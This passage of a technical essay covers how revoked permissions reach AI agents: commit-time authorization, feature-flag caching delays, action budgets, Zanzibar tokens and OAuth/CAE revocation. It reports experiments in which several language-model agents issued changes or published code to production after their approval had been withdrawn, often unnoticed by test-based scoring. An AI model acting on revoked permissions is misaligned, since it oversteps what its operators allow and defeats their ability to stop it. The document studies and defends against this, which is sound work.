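The system may apply the effect if at least one of the justifications offered is valid. If one manager withdraws approval for a refund but another manager's approval for it remains valid, the refund can go ahead.

The Coherent condition prevents a program from combining one approval with the evidence for another. Suppose manager A approves the refund while the order record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and manager B approves the refund on the basis of version 8 but later withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for an approval in force and for evidence that matches version 8 finds A's approval and B's evidence. Both checks pass, even though nobody currently approves a refund on version 8 of the order. Santos-Grueiro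 found this mistake only in cases constructed for the tests, so it may be rare in practice.

### Checking and acting in one step

The conditions would not close the gap if the system tested them first and acted afterwards. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the test and the effect form one indivisible, or atomic, operation:

1. The agent requests the refund. Trusted software collects signed evidence directly from the systems that own each fact, so the agent cannot supply or alter it.
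2. A program called CommitGate looks for a complete justification and rejects the request if there is none. A positive answer is only provisional.
3. The system that records the refund locks the relevant records, tests the justification again, applies the effect, and releases the lock.

A revocation can no longer arrive between the permission check and the refund taking effect. If it arrives before step 3, the system refuses the refund. If it arrives after step 3, the refund was authorised when it took effect.

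Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate's path with weaker checks in 300 runs, using one service for approvals and another for support tickets. Checking only the ticket's version let through every change whose approval had been revoked, because revoking an approval doesn't alter the ticket. A program that reread both services just before writing blocked changes whose approval had already been revoked, but missed every case where the approval was revoked between the rereading and the write. CommitGate's path refused both kinds of change and still applied the legitimate ones.

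No single lock covers two separate services, so the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact effect, works once and expires after a set time. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. An unused reservation can still be used after a revocation until it expires. If it lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the effect can occur up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation. For a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to within 0.1 seconds, the limit is 10.2 seconds.

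The zero in the refund table holds only if the shop's flag service and its payment company can take part in one atomic operation. The two normally run on separate systems, often in separate businesses. Without that operation, the shop has a short gap of known length, during which the refund agent could pay out at most once.

Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the central guarantee that every effect passing through such a system has a valid justification at the moment it occurs. The proof assumes that no effect bypasses the system and that step 3 is indivisible.

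### How five models responded to a withdrawn approval

An operator might hope to do without all this by telling the agent to respect revocations. Santos-Grueiro tested that hope on 18 tasks with five models. The instructions permitted a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through each task, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. In some runs the agent got no signal, in others it got a factual notice, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorised effect, on a path with no protection:

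| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the requests.)

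The test's design partly explains the first column. When the test silently withdrew an approval, the agent could not find out, so any task it completed counted as unauthorised. An agent could have seen some of the other changes by rereading the record, but the models mostly missed those too. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 of these 14 tasks without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen did worse, mostly because it sent the final write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. This happened in 12 of its 15 failures. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

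An operator who turns off refunds should therefore tell the agent as well as the gateway. But a notice can't replace the final check, because the revocation may come after the last time the agent reads anything. The protected path had no unauthorised effects with any model, but this follows from the design, since the same rule decided what to refuse and what to count as unauthorised. The more informative result is that the protected path refused no writes in the runs where nothing had changed.

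### Publishing code after a revocation

The second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production, the version of the software that real users run. In some runs, the experiment revoked the permission to publish to production without notice after the agent had read it. In that situation, the instructions allowed the agent to publish instead to staging, a separate area for trying out new versions, for which it had a separate permission.

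GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did four such runs without protection, where the system checked only that the code repository was in the expected state. All 12 revoked publications went through. With commit-time authorization, no revoked publications went through, and all 12 publications in the runs without a revocation succeeded. This difference is unsurprising, since the unprotected system never checked the permission. After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other, so a refusal late in a long task didn't waste the work. No agent had looked up the status of its permission before first trying to publish.

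Qwen and Gemma published something in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed to finish the task, so their results provide almost no evidence about revocation.

All the code that the three stronger models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorised publications, so a team that looked only at test results would have missed the violations. The same problem appeared in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a well-known agent benchmark. In 13 runs, an agent changed a customer's records just after losing permission to do so, and every run received full marks under the benchmark's official scoring.

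### Cost and limits

On average, the first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer with CommitGate than with a simpler program that received the same evidence and also committed atomically. The difference measures the time added by CommitGate's general format for evidence. The complete path between two services, including the reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The refund agent makes a call every two seconds, so even 57 milliseconds is less than 3% of the interval, and only refunds would need the full procedure.

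Refusing legitimate actions may be a bigger problem than the delay. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version that the other 15 approvals depended on. Similarly, when agents sent two approved changes to a ticket in a single message, the first change invalidated the approval for the second. Policies can also be stricter than necessary. In some LangChain tests, the system refused a change because somebody had edited a part of the ticket that the agent had never read. An operator can reduce such refusals by tying an approval only to the facts that matter, but has to know which facts those are.

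A check at the commit point will miss a change in any relevant fact that the policy omits. It can also be bypassed if there is another route into the payment system, just as a monitor can be bypassed through an unregistered gateway. The check cannot recover information that the agent disclosed before reaching the commit point.

The experiments don't measure how often real agents act on revoked permissions. The 18 tasks were synthetic, each ran once under each condition, and Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies. Another researcher's reimplementation of the method let through invalid effects in 44.5% of cases. Santos-Grueiro attributes this to differences in the policy and in the system that applies the effects, which is plausible because the guarantee depends on both.

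The design refuses an action when required evidence is missing, so if the approval service goes down, refunds stop once outstanding reservations expire. Santos-Grueiro did not test such an outage.

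## How long a cached permission outlives its revocation

In the refund example, a check at every tool call prevents up to 450 wrong refunds, but only if each check reads the flag's current value. The enforcement point normally reads the SDK's copy, which may be out of date, and checking more often does not update it.

How old the copy can get depends on whether the SDK polls for changes or receives them over a stream.

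### Polling and the speed-times-delay bound

The flag service Unleash has its server SDKs poll every 15 seconds by default, according to Unleash's *SDK overview*. With that setting, the refund agent's morning could go like this:

1. At 09:59:58 the SDK polls and receives "on".
2. At 10:00:00 the operator switches refunds off.
3. At 10:00:10 the model requests a refund. The enforcement point finds "on" in the copy and makes the payment.
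4. At 10:00:13 the SDK polls again and receives "off".

If the poll succeeds, the longest delay is one polling interval plus the request time. If it fails, the SDK waits for the next poll, which adds another interval.

The delay also limits the harm. Let v be the number of calls per second that use the capability, and let Δ be the longest time between the switch-off and the update of the copy. Calls made during that time pass the check and later calls fail it, so:

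calls allowed after revocation ≤ v × Δ (rounded up to a whole call)

The refund agent issues 180 refunds an hour, or 0.05 a second. With a 60-second poll, up to 0.05 × 60 = 3 refunds can pass the check after the switch-off. The average is 1.5, because the operator is equally likely to switch the capability off at any point in the interval. With a stream that takes 200 milliseconds to deliver the change, the average is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so about one switch-off in a hundred would let a refund through. These figures exclude refunds that passed the check before the switch-off and are still waiting for payment.

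The speed v is the combined rate of all agents that use the capability. If the shop ran 100 copies of the refund agent, together they would issue five refunds a second, and polling every 60 seconds would allow up to 300 refunds after revocation.

Default intervals vary widely. Datadog documents 30 seconds for its feature flags, and AWS documents 45 seconds for AppConfig Agent, a helper program (not an AI agent) that fetches settings. ConfigCat's *Polling Modes & Caching* gives 60 seconds, Optimizely's *Configure Network Settings* five minutes, and Kameleoon's *Feature flags configuration and bucketing* one hour. For streaming, LaunchDarkly's *Key Concepts* gives a typical delay of under 200 milliseconds. The table applies the bound to these figures and excludes request time.

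| Flag system | Delay | Refund agent, at most | Agent making 100 calls a second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaunchDarkly, streaming | 200 milliseconds | 1 | 20 |
| Unleash | 15 seconds | 1 | 1,500 |
| Datadog | 30 seconds | 2 | 3,000 |
| AWS AppConfig Agent | 45 seconds | 3 | 4,500 |
| ConfigCat | 60 seconds | 3 | 6,000 |
| Optimizely | 5 minutes | 15 | 30,000 |
| Kameleoon | 60 minutes | 180 | 360,000 |

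Operators can shorten all the polling intervals, and Kameleoon also sells streaming as a paid option.

Some SDKs don't poll on a fixed schedule. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on its Azure configuration service describes a web program that checks for changes only when a request comes in, and at most once every 30 seconds. The refresh runs in the background, so the request that triggers it may still get the old value. If no requests come in, the cached copy can become hours old. If an agent has been idle since 09:00, its first refund at 11:00 could go through on a two-hour-old "on". This does little harm, because usually only one or two actions get through before the refresh finishes.

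Kameleoon's browser SDK can use an old flag value for one more page load after the refresh interval has passed. In the company's example, the interval is 15 minutes, someone turns off a flag at 10 minutes, and a visitor returns at 20 minutes. The visitor's first page uses the cached "on" while the SDK fetches the new value in the background, and the new value applies from the next page. This makes pages load quickly, but for a kill switch it would be safer to wait for the new value.

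### When a stream goes quiet

Streaming removes the polling interval, but its failures can be harder to notice because a broken stream can look the same as one with no updates, whereas a failed poll gets no answer.

Flag services send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that a connection still works. A release note from LaunchDarkly (2018) for its browser SDK describes a heartbeat every three minutes and a five-minute timeout. If the connection dies without an error just before the operator revokes a permission, the SDK may take five minutes to notice. The refund agent could issue 15 refunds in that time, compared with three if the SDK polled every 60 seconds and the polls still got through. Network equipment can also cut the connection. LaunchDarkly's relay sends a heartbeat every three minutes, but the company warns that Amazon's load balancers close connections after 60 idle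 seconds by default.

The SDK then has to reconnect. Statsig's *Forward Proxy* describes an SDK that waits 10 seconds before its first retry, then 50, 250 and 1,250 seconds, and starts polling instead if the fourth retry fails. The four waits add up to 26 minutes, enough time for 78 refunds. Even a six-minute fault can leave the SDK disconnected for another 20 minutes, because it has already made its third retry and won't make the fourth until then.

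Some SDKs don't recover from an outage on their own. After one outage, LaunchDarkly told customers that they might have to restart their applications because some SDKs had logged "giving up permanently", according to *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate*. LaunchDarkly's in-memory copy of the flags never expires by default, so an agent in such an application could keep using an old "on" value until somebody restarted the application, even after the flag service was working again.

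A slow poll alongside the stream would limit these delays. Two incidents in August 2026 support using both. On 17 August, a fault at LaunchDarkly's content delivery provider delayed polling updates in an incident that lasted nearly five and a half hours, according to Pulsetic's *Flag Updates via Polling API delayed* (2026). On 26 August, new streaming connections had higher error rates for 12 minutes, while existing streams kept working and fewer than 1% of polling requests failed, according to LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026). An SDK that used both polling and streaming would have had a working route during the second incident, and probably during the first.

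### Relays and expiring copies

Large companies often put a relay between their programs and the flag service, so that thousands of SDKs don't all contact the service directly. The relay holds its own copy of the flags, which adds another delay. Unleash's *Configure Enterprise Edge* lists a default polling interval of 15 seconds for the relay. If the relay polls just before the operator revokes the permission, and an SDK polls the relay just before the relay's next update, the change takes almost 30 seconds to reach the SDK. Unleash's *Enterprise Edge overview* explains that operators can connect one relay to another, and each extra relay with the same setting adds up to 15 seconds.

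Switching the relay to streaming removes only the relay's part of the delay. An SDK that still polls the relay every 15 seconds can be 15 seconds behind it. Unleash's *Configure streaming*, which describes a beta feature, says that streaming between the SDK and the relay is not available in all SDKs and not yet recommended for production.

A relay can also hide how old a value is. When Unleash's relay loses its connection to the flag service, it keeps answering SDKs from its last known state. The SDK's polls still succeed, but they return the old "on" value. An operator who wants to limit the age of a permission must therefore count from the relay's last contact with the flag service, not from the SDK's last successful poll.

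An SDK can also limit the age of its cached copy by letting it expire. In ConfigCat's "lazy loading" mode, the SDK keeps a downloaded copy for 60 seconds by default, and the first check after that triggers a new download. This sets the same age limit as polling every 60 seconds, but the SDK makes no requests while the program is idle.

Expiry helps only if the new copy comes from an up-to-date source. LaunchDarkly's *Relay Proxy guidelines* describe a relay that can store flags in a database and keep values in memory for 30 seconds by default. When a value expires, the relay reads it again from the database, which may have missed a change. LaunchDarkly recommends never letting these values expire, because otherwise a relay that loses its database would drop them and leave programs with their default values. This protects ordinary features from an outage, but it also removes a limit on how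 long a revoked permission can last.

### Whether polling is enough for agents

Unleash's *Streaming flags is a paper tiger* argues against streaming flag updates because most flags, unlike chat programs and stock tickers, control things that can wait a few seconds. It also argues that a stream fails when the network does, and that streaming mainly makes up for the distance between a customer's programs and a flag service on the public internet. A company that runs the service or a relay next to its own programs can poll it within milliseconds.

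This is largely right for the refund agent. A 15-second poll permits at most one refund after the switch-off, and the operator probably needed much longer than 15 seconds to notice the problem. If the agent had been making mistakes for ten minutes, it had already issued 30 wrong refunds, and a faster connection would have prevented at most one more.

The argument is weaker for fast agents and for actions that nobody can undo. An agent that deletes 100 database rows a second can delete 1,500 in 15 seconds. A nearby relay doesn't solve this by itself, because even if it answers in two milliseconds, the SDK doesn't receive the revocation until its next poll. But the relay does let the SDK poll often with little overhead, and polling every second reduces the number of deleted rows to 100.

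Vendors have also moved towards faster updates. DevCycle's *Realtime Updates is Now the Default in Server-Side SDKs* (2025) announced the change in January, and Unleash now offers streaming to its relay. Eppo, another flag vendor, gives kill switches as an example of when having the latest values can be important. An operator can reasonably poll for most flags and use faster delivery only where v × Δ is too high.

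### Parakhin's comparison with processor caches

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares outdated permissions to a long-standing problem in chip design. A processor with several cores keeps copies of the same data in a small, fast memory, called a cache, beside each core. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become outdated. A set of rules called a cache-coherence protocol stops the cores from using these outdated copies.

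The best-known protocol, MESI, takes its name from the four states that a copy can have. Parakhin matches each one to a state of an agent's permission:

| State | In a processor | In Parakhin's model |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | One core may write to its copy | The agent may pass the permission on to other agents |
| Exclusive | Only one core has a copy | Only one agent has the permission |
| Shared | Several cores have copies to read | Several agents have the same permission |
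| Invalid | The core may not use its copy | The authority has revoked the permission |

The agent can still act after the authority has sent a revocation but before the agent has confirmed it, and this is when the unauthorised actions happen. Parakhin argues that models which treat revocation as instantaneous leave out this period.

The comparison isn't exact, as Parakhin acknowledges. A chip's wiring guarantees that changes reach its cores, but a network between companies doesn't. Permissions can also expire or run out, which the basic MESI states don't cover. The comparison still suggests a new kind of limit. Some graphics processors update their cached copies at set points in the work instead of after a set time. The equivalent for an agent is an action budget, under which a permission lapses after n actions unless the agent renews it.

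Parakhin gives a bound for each of four strategies and tests them in a simulator that divides time into equal steps called ticks. In the main test, one agent that updates sales records performs 100 actions per tick, and the authority revokes its permission at tick 0.

| Strategy | How the revocation takes effect | Bound on later actions | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | The authority notifies the agent at once | v × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 |
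| Check-on-use | The agent asks at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Lease | The permission lapses after a set time | v × length of lease | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Action budget | The permission lapses after n actions | n | 50 |

The first three bounds are versions of v × Δ. The fourth is n, however fast the agent acts. Suppose the agent has used k of its n actions when the authority revokes the permission. It can perform the other n − k, which is at most n, but must then ask for a new budget, which the authority refuses. This assumes that whoever grants renewals reads the true record. If a relay with an old copy grants them, the agent can get another n actions.

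The simulated agent checks only every 23 ticks, not before every action as the name "check-on-use" suggests, so the strategy is a form of polling. Its result of 2,400 actions is also not fairly comparable with the eager result, because the two were calculated with different network delays. The check-on-use figure uses a delay of one tick, while the eager figure uses the five ticks given in the scenario's settings. Check-on-use would permit 2,800 actions with a five-tick delay, and the eager strategy would permit 100 with a one-tick delay.

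All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario is random. The results match the formulas exactly, which shows that the simulator follows the formulas but is not evidence about real networks.

### What an action budget adds

Parakhin's main result is a 120-fold drop in harm, from 6,000 actions under the lease to 50 under the budget, mostly because the agent renews more often under the budget. At 100 actions per tick, a budget of 50 runs out every half tick, while the simulated lease lasts 60 ticks, so the budget requires 120 times as many renewals. A lease of half a tick would also permit 100 × 0.5 = 50 actions.

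The budget has a real advantage when the agent's speed changes:

| Actions per tick | Allowed after revocation: half-tick lease | Allowed after revocation: budget of 50 | Renewals per tick: lease | Renewals per tick: budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 2 | 20 |

An operator who sets a lease has to guess how fast the agent will act. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or an attacker takes control of it, it may act ten times as fast as expected, and the lease then permits ten times the harm. With a budget, the harm stays the same, but the agent has to renew the budget ten times as often.

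Those renewals can slow the agent down. Parakhin puts the overhead for a budget of 50 at 2%, because one action in 50 requires a renewal, and assumes each renewal takes one tick. But at 100 actions per tick, the agent would work for half a tick and then wait for a whole one, so its speed would fall to about 33 actions per tick. It could shorten the wait by renewing early, when it has, say, ten actions left. A revocation just after the renewal would then leave it with 60 actions instead of 50.

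For slow agents, a budget can be worse than a short delay. With a budget of 50, the refund agent could keep issuing refunds for almost 17 minutes after the switch-off, while a 60-second poll would stop it after three. An idle agent could use up its budget days later. A budget also helped little in Parakhin's banking scenario, in which ten agents act only about every second tick. On average, 32.3 unauthorised actions got through with a budget of 60, compared with 29.9 under a lease and 14.9 under eager notices. The timing favoured the lease, because the revocation came at tick 100 of a 120-tick lease.

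In a third scenario, an agent suddenly sped up and a monitor automatically revoked its permission. The budget allowed 16 actions and the lease about 2,951, a 184-fold difference. But the lease was set to 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so the lease could not expire during the run.

Time-limited permissions can be workable even for agents that perform more than about ten actions a second, although Parakhin concludes that such agents should not have them. At ten actions a second, a one-second lease permits ten actions, which may be acceptable if the service can handle a renewal every second. An operator can also combine a time limit with an action limit. If a permission lapses after time L or n actions, whichever comes first, an agent performing v actions a second can perform at most the smaller of v × L and n. With a 60-second lease and a budget of 50, the refund agent would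 normally issue no more than three refunds after the switch-off, and no more than 50 even if it went out of control.

A budget that counts actions doesn't limit the harm each action can do. Parakhin points out that a compromised agent could use its last 50 actions to do the most damaging things it can. For refunds, a dollar limit would be more useful than a limit on calls.

Budgets also add up across agents, so 20 agents with a budget of 50 actions each can perform 1,000 actions after a revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with purchases. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two others and lets each buy one. Each purchase passes its own check, but together the agents buy two items. The remedy is to keep one shared total and have each agent reserve its part before acting, so that the others can't use it. To reserve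 its part, an agent must contact whoever keeps the total, which brings back some of the delay that local budgets avoid.

### Permission changes in the wrong order

A copy can be wrong in another way. If it has received a later change but not an earlier one, it may allow something that was never permitted at any time. Google had to prevent this in Zanzibar, the system that checks permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other products. Zanzibar stores more than two trillion permission records and keeps copies of them in more than 30 places. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, call the danger the "new enemy" problem and give this example:

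1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may open a folder.
2. Alice asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder. The documents take their permissions from the folder.
3. Bob tries to open one of the new documents.

If the server has received the second change but not the first, it lets Bob read the documents. Bob never had permission to read them, because Charlie moved them into the folder after Bob had lost access to it. A shorter delay makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

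Zanzibar prevents this by giving every change a timestamp that respects the order of events and running each check against the records as they stood at a single moment. Bob was removed from the list before the documents were added to the folder, so he is already off the list at any moment when the documents are there.

This still leaves the case where the permission is old and only the content is new. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and Charlie then adds a paragraph to it. A server with a copy from before the removal would show Bob the new paragraph. Zanzibar handles this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie:

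1. When Charlie saves the paragraph, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may make the change. Zanzibar returns a token containing a time later than all earlier permission changes, including Bob's removal.
2. The application stores the token together with the new version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token with its request. Zanzibar must use records at least as recent as the token, so it sees the removal and refuses.

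Tokens let Zanzibar answer most checks from a nearby copy of its records. It could avoid tokens by always reading the latest records, but many checks would then have to wait for a server in another region. Checks with tokens more than ten seconds old rarely need a distant server, and Pang and colleagues report about a hundred times as many of these as checks with newer tokens.

An operator could use the same idea for flags by numbering each change and attaching the latest number to every new task. An enforcement point with an older copy would have to update it before acting on the task. Part of this already exists, since Unleash's relays report which numbered revision they have. But the number guarantees only that the check includes changes up to that number. The refund agent's session began at 08:30, so a number attached then would not force the enforcement point to pick up the 10:00 switch-off.

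Zanzibar has a stricter rule for changes to content, which it always checks against the latest permission records. The shop could likewise let its agent use the local copy for order lookups but require it to read the current value from the flag service before each refund. This would add only 180 requests an hour and remove the polling delay for refunds, but the agent could not issue refunds while the flag service was unreachable.

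## What revoking access tokens has taught

Besides the permission that the flag gives it, the refund agent's program has to prove to the payment service that it may request a payment before the service pays a customer, usually with an access token. Web companies have been revoking access tokens for more than a decade and have tried several ways to make revocation take effect sooner.

### Why a signed token outlives the issuer's decision

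An access token is a string that represents a permission somebody has granted to a program. Many web services use tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. An issuer, which the standard calls an authorization server, gives the program a token to attach to each request. This is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, distinguish two designs. A token can be a handle, like a cloakroom ticket, in which case the service has to ask the issuer what it stands for. Or it can be self-contained, with the permissions and the expiry time written in the token and the issuer's digital signature attached. A service checks a self-contained token like this:

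1. It uses the issuer's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.
2. It compares the expiry time with the clock.
3. It confirms that the listed permissions cover the request.

The service checks the token without contacting anyone. If the issuer decides to revoke the token at 10:00, its text and signature don't change, so it keeps passing the checks until it expires. The issuer can't edit the token, because the agent's program has it. The issuer could withdraw its signing key, but that would also cancel every other token signed with that key.

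Suppose the refund agent's token has an hour left when the operator turns refunds off at 10:00. The flag stops refunds that go through the enforcement point, but not refunds from a child agent or script that uses the token to call the payment service directly. If the payment service checks only the token, up to 180 more refunds can go out by 11:00.

### Shorter lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. The program keeps a second credential, called a refresh token, and exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires. The issuer can refuse the exchange, so the access token is a lease, and the v × Δ bound applies with the token's lifetime as Δ. A five-minute token permits 15 refunds after revocation instead of 180.

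If an access token lasts five minutes instead of an hour, the agent has to renew it 12 times an hour instead of once, and an outage of more than five minutes at the issuer stops the agent. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and abandoned them as a general solution. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, shorter lifetimes made applications less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks".

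### Asking the issuer at each use

A service can instead send each token to the issuer and ask whether it is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the request and the reply. For a revoked token, the reply is just "active: false", with no reason, so that the issuer doesn't disclose more than it must. If the service asks every time, it refuses the first call it checks after the revocation.

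Like reading the flag service before each refund, introspection makes every call depend on the issuer. An agent making 100 calls a second would add 360,000 requests an hour. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, doesn't offer introspection. Microsoft's stated reason is that an extra round trip for every call is too expensive and doesn't scale, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security firm ERNW.

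A service can save traffic by caching the issuer's replies, but a revoked token then keeps working until the cached reply expires. Richer's standard forbids caching a reply beyond the token's own expiry time and otherwise deliberately leaves the period to the designer. In a mailing-list exchange with the standard's editor, Justin (2014), a reviewer argued that a recommended period could do harm because people might adopt it without considering the implications. Developers might adopt the default polling intervals of flag SDKs in the same way.

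### Revocation requests

Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard lets a program tell the issuer to cancel a token. It describes the cancellation as immediate, but adds that in practice notice of it may reach some servers later than others. It says implementers should keep this delay short but sets no maximum.

Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but are only advised to support revoking access tokens. An operator who revokes only the access token may achieve little, because the agent's program can use its refresh token to get another. If the issuer answers with the status code 503, the program must assume that the token still exists. The issuer returns the success code, 200, even for an invalid token, so an operator who pastes in the wrong string will get a 200 while the real token still works.

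The request also goes only to the issuer. A service that checks each token with the issuer will learn that it was revoked, but one that only reads self-contained tokens may keep accepting it, so the 180 refunds can still go out. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the request mainly for programs that have finished with a token, for instance because a user logged out, not as a defence against theft. A program can revoke only its own tokens, so an operator who no longer trusts the agent's program needs another way to reach the issuer, such as an administrator's page.

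### Lists of revoked tokens

The issuer can also publish a list of revoked tokens, much as certificate authorities do for website certificates, and services can download it at intervals. A draft OAuth standard for such lists expired without adoption, but some products have their own. Legant, a project that issues tokens to agents, publishes a signed list of the identifiers of revoked tokens that have not yet expired. The list stays short because expired tokens drop off it. If an operator revokes 20 tokens an hour and each lasts at most an hour, the list never has more than about 20 entries.

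In Legant's example, a service downloads the list every 10 seconds from a server that may cache it for 5 seconds. A revocation can therefore take about 15 seconds to reach the service, long enough for one refund to go through. Each list has a version number, and the service rejects any list older than the one it has, so an attacker can't undo a revocation by replaying an earlier list.

If the downloads stop, the service by default accepts any unexpired token that isn't on the last list it downloaded. The operator can instead make it refuse all tokens once the list reaches a set age, such as 30 seconds. According to Legant's documentation, revocation cannot physically be both instant and offline, because a service that contacts nobody cannot learn of a decision made after the issuer signed the token.

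### Pushed security events

In the last remedy, the issuer notifies services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body for identity standards, approved three specifications for this in September 2025. The two that matter most here are the Shared Signals Framework, which covers how one system sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events.

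The events in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) apply to "human or robotic users", and two of them suit agents well. "Session revoked" ends a session. "Token claims change" gives the new value of something written in a token, such as a role reduced from full administrator to read-only. An issuer could use this second event to withdraw refunds but keep order lookups, as a feature flag does.

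An event can also include the time of the change, separately from the time the sender created the message. The two are 168 seconds apart in one of the specification's invented examples. Including the time of the change is useful because a service that receives the event at 10:03, for a change made at 10:00, can look for refunds it allowed in between.

Products may not support the partial withdrawal. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for different vendors' products to work together, covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not changed token claims. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise the profile and restart its review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

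Pushed events need little traffic, but they work only if they arrive and the receiver acts on them. In the Keycloak experiment, the receiver confirmed and stored each revocation while four gateways kept allowing calls.

The table compares the remedies for the refund agent, assuming a self-contained token with an hour left unless the row gives another lifetime. It leaves out request times and any refunds that passed a check before 10:00.

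| Remedy | Longest delay | Refunds after 10:00, at most | Extra traffic | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 180 | None | The service's clock |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 15 | 12 renewals an hour | Issuer reachable every 5 minutes |
| Asking the issuer at each use | None | 0 | One request per call | Issuer reachable at every call |
| Revocation request alone | 1 hour | 180 | One request | Services that ask the issuer |
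| List, downloaded every 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 | 360 downloads an hour | List still arriving |
| Pushed event, with Microsoft's documented delay | 15 minutes | 45 | One message per change | Delivery and a receiver that acts |

### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

The 15 minutes in the last row come from a large deployment of pushed events. Microsoft's Entra issues the tokens that programs use to reach services such as Exchange (email), SharePoint (files) and Teams. Continuous access evaluation, or CAE, lets those services reject a token before it expires. Five events trigger it:

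- Somebody deletes or disables the user's account.
- Somebody changes or resets the user's password.
- Somebody turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Entra's risk detection rates the user as high-risk.

After such an event, Entra notifies the services. When a program next presents the user's token, the service finds the event, refuses the request and replies with a "claim challenge". This tells the program to ignore the unexpired token in its cache and return to Entra, which repeats its checks and may ask the user to sign in. Older programs can't handle the challenge because they were written to assume that a token works until it expires.

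Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes while the event spreads. Changes to access policies and group memberships can take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. An administrator who can't wait can revoke the user's sessions, which is one of the five events. Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to restore access after an administrator re-enables a disabled account.

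An ordinary Entra token lasts an hour by default, while a CAE token can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft reasons that tokens can last longer because access now ends in response to events, without relying on expiry. Programs are more stable because they renew their tokens less often, and Microsoft maintains that this does not reduce security.

That holds only if the event exists and arrives. If the payment service accepted 28-hour tokens and missed the event, the refund agent, at 180 refunds an hour, could issue 5,040 refunds instead of the 180 possible with a one-hour token. An operator can avoid the longer token lifetime by setting a sign-in frequency in Entra. Any value returns CAE tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes, as Insinuator confirmed.

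ERNW also timed the revocations by triggering events on four services and sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the tokens. Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. These times are rough because ERNW took three measurements for each combination, but they are well under the documented 15 minutes.

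Only a change of network location took effect immediately, in every measurement. This is weak evidence that the channel between Entra and the services is sound, although Insinuator treats it as proof. According to Microsoft, the service already has a copy of the location policy and sees the address each request comes from, so it can refuse a request without waiting for a message from Entra. A change to the policy itself still has to reach the service.

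Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. Of 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the researchers could read, 33 supported CAE, and only seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens. Other companies have no public interface for adding CAE to their own services, so the shop couldn't add it to its own payment service. The program that requests a token also chooses whether to ask for CAE, so someone who steals a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can ask for an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't revoke. A safeguard against a misbehaving agent shouldn't depend on a choice the agent's own program makes.

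### CAE for software

An unattended agent signs in as software rather than as a person. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a narrower version of continuous access evaluation for software. It covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, and it responds only when an administrator disables or deletes the software's identity or when Entra rates that identity as high-risk. It excludes managed identities, a common type that Microsoft's cloud manages for the customer.

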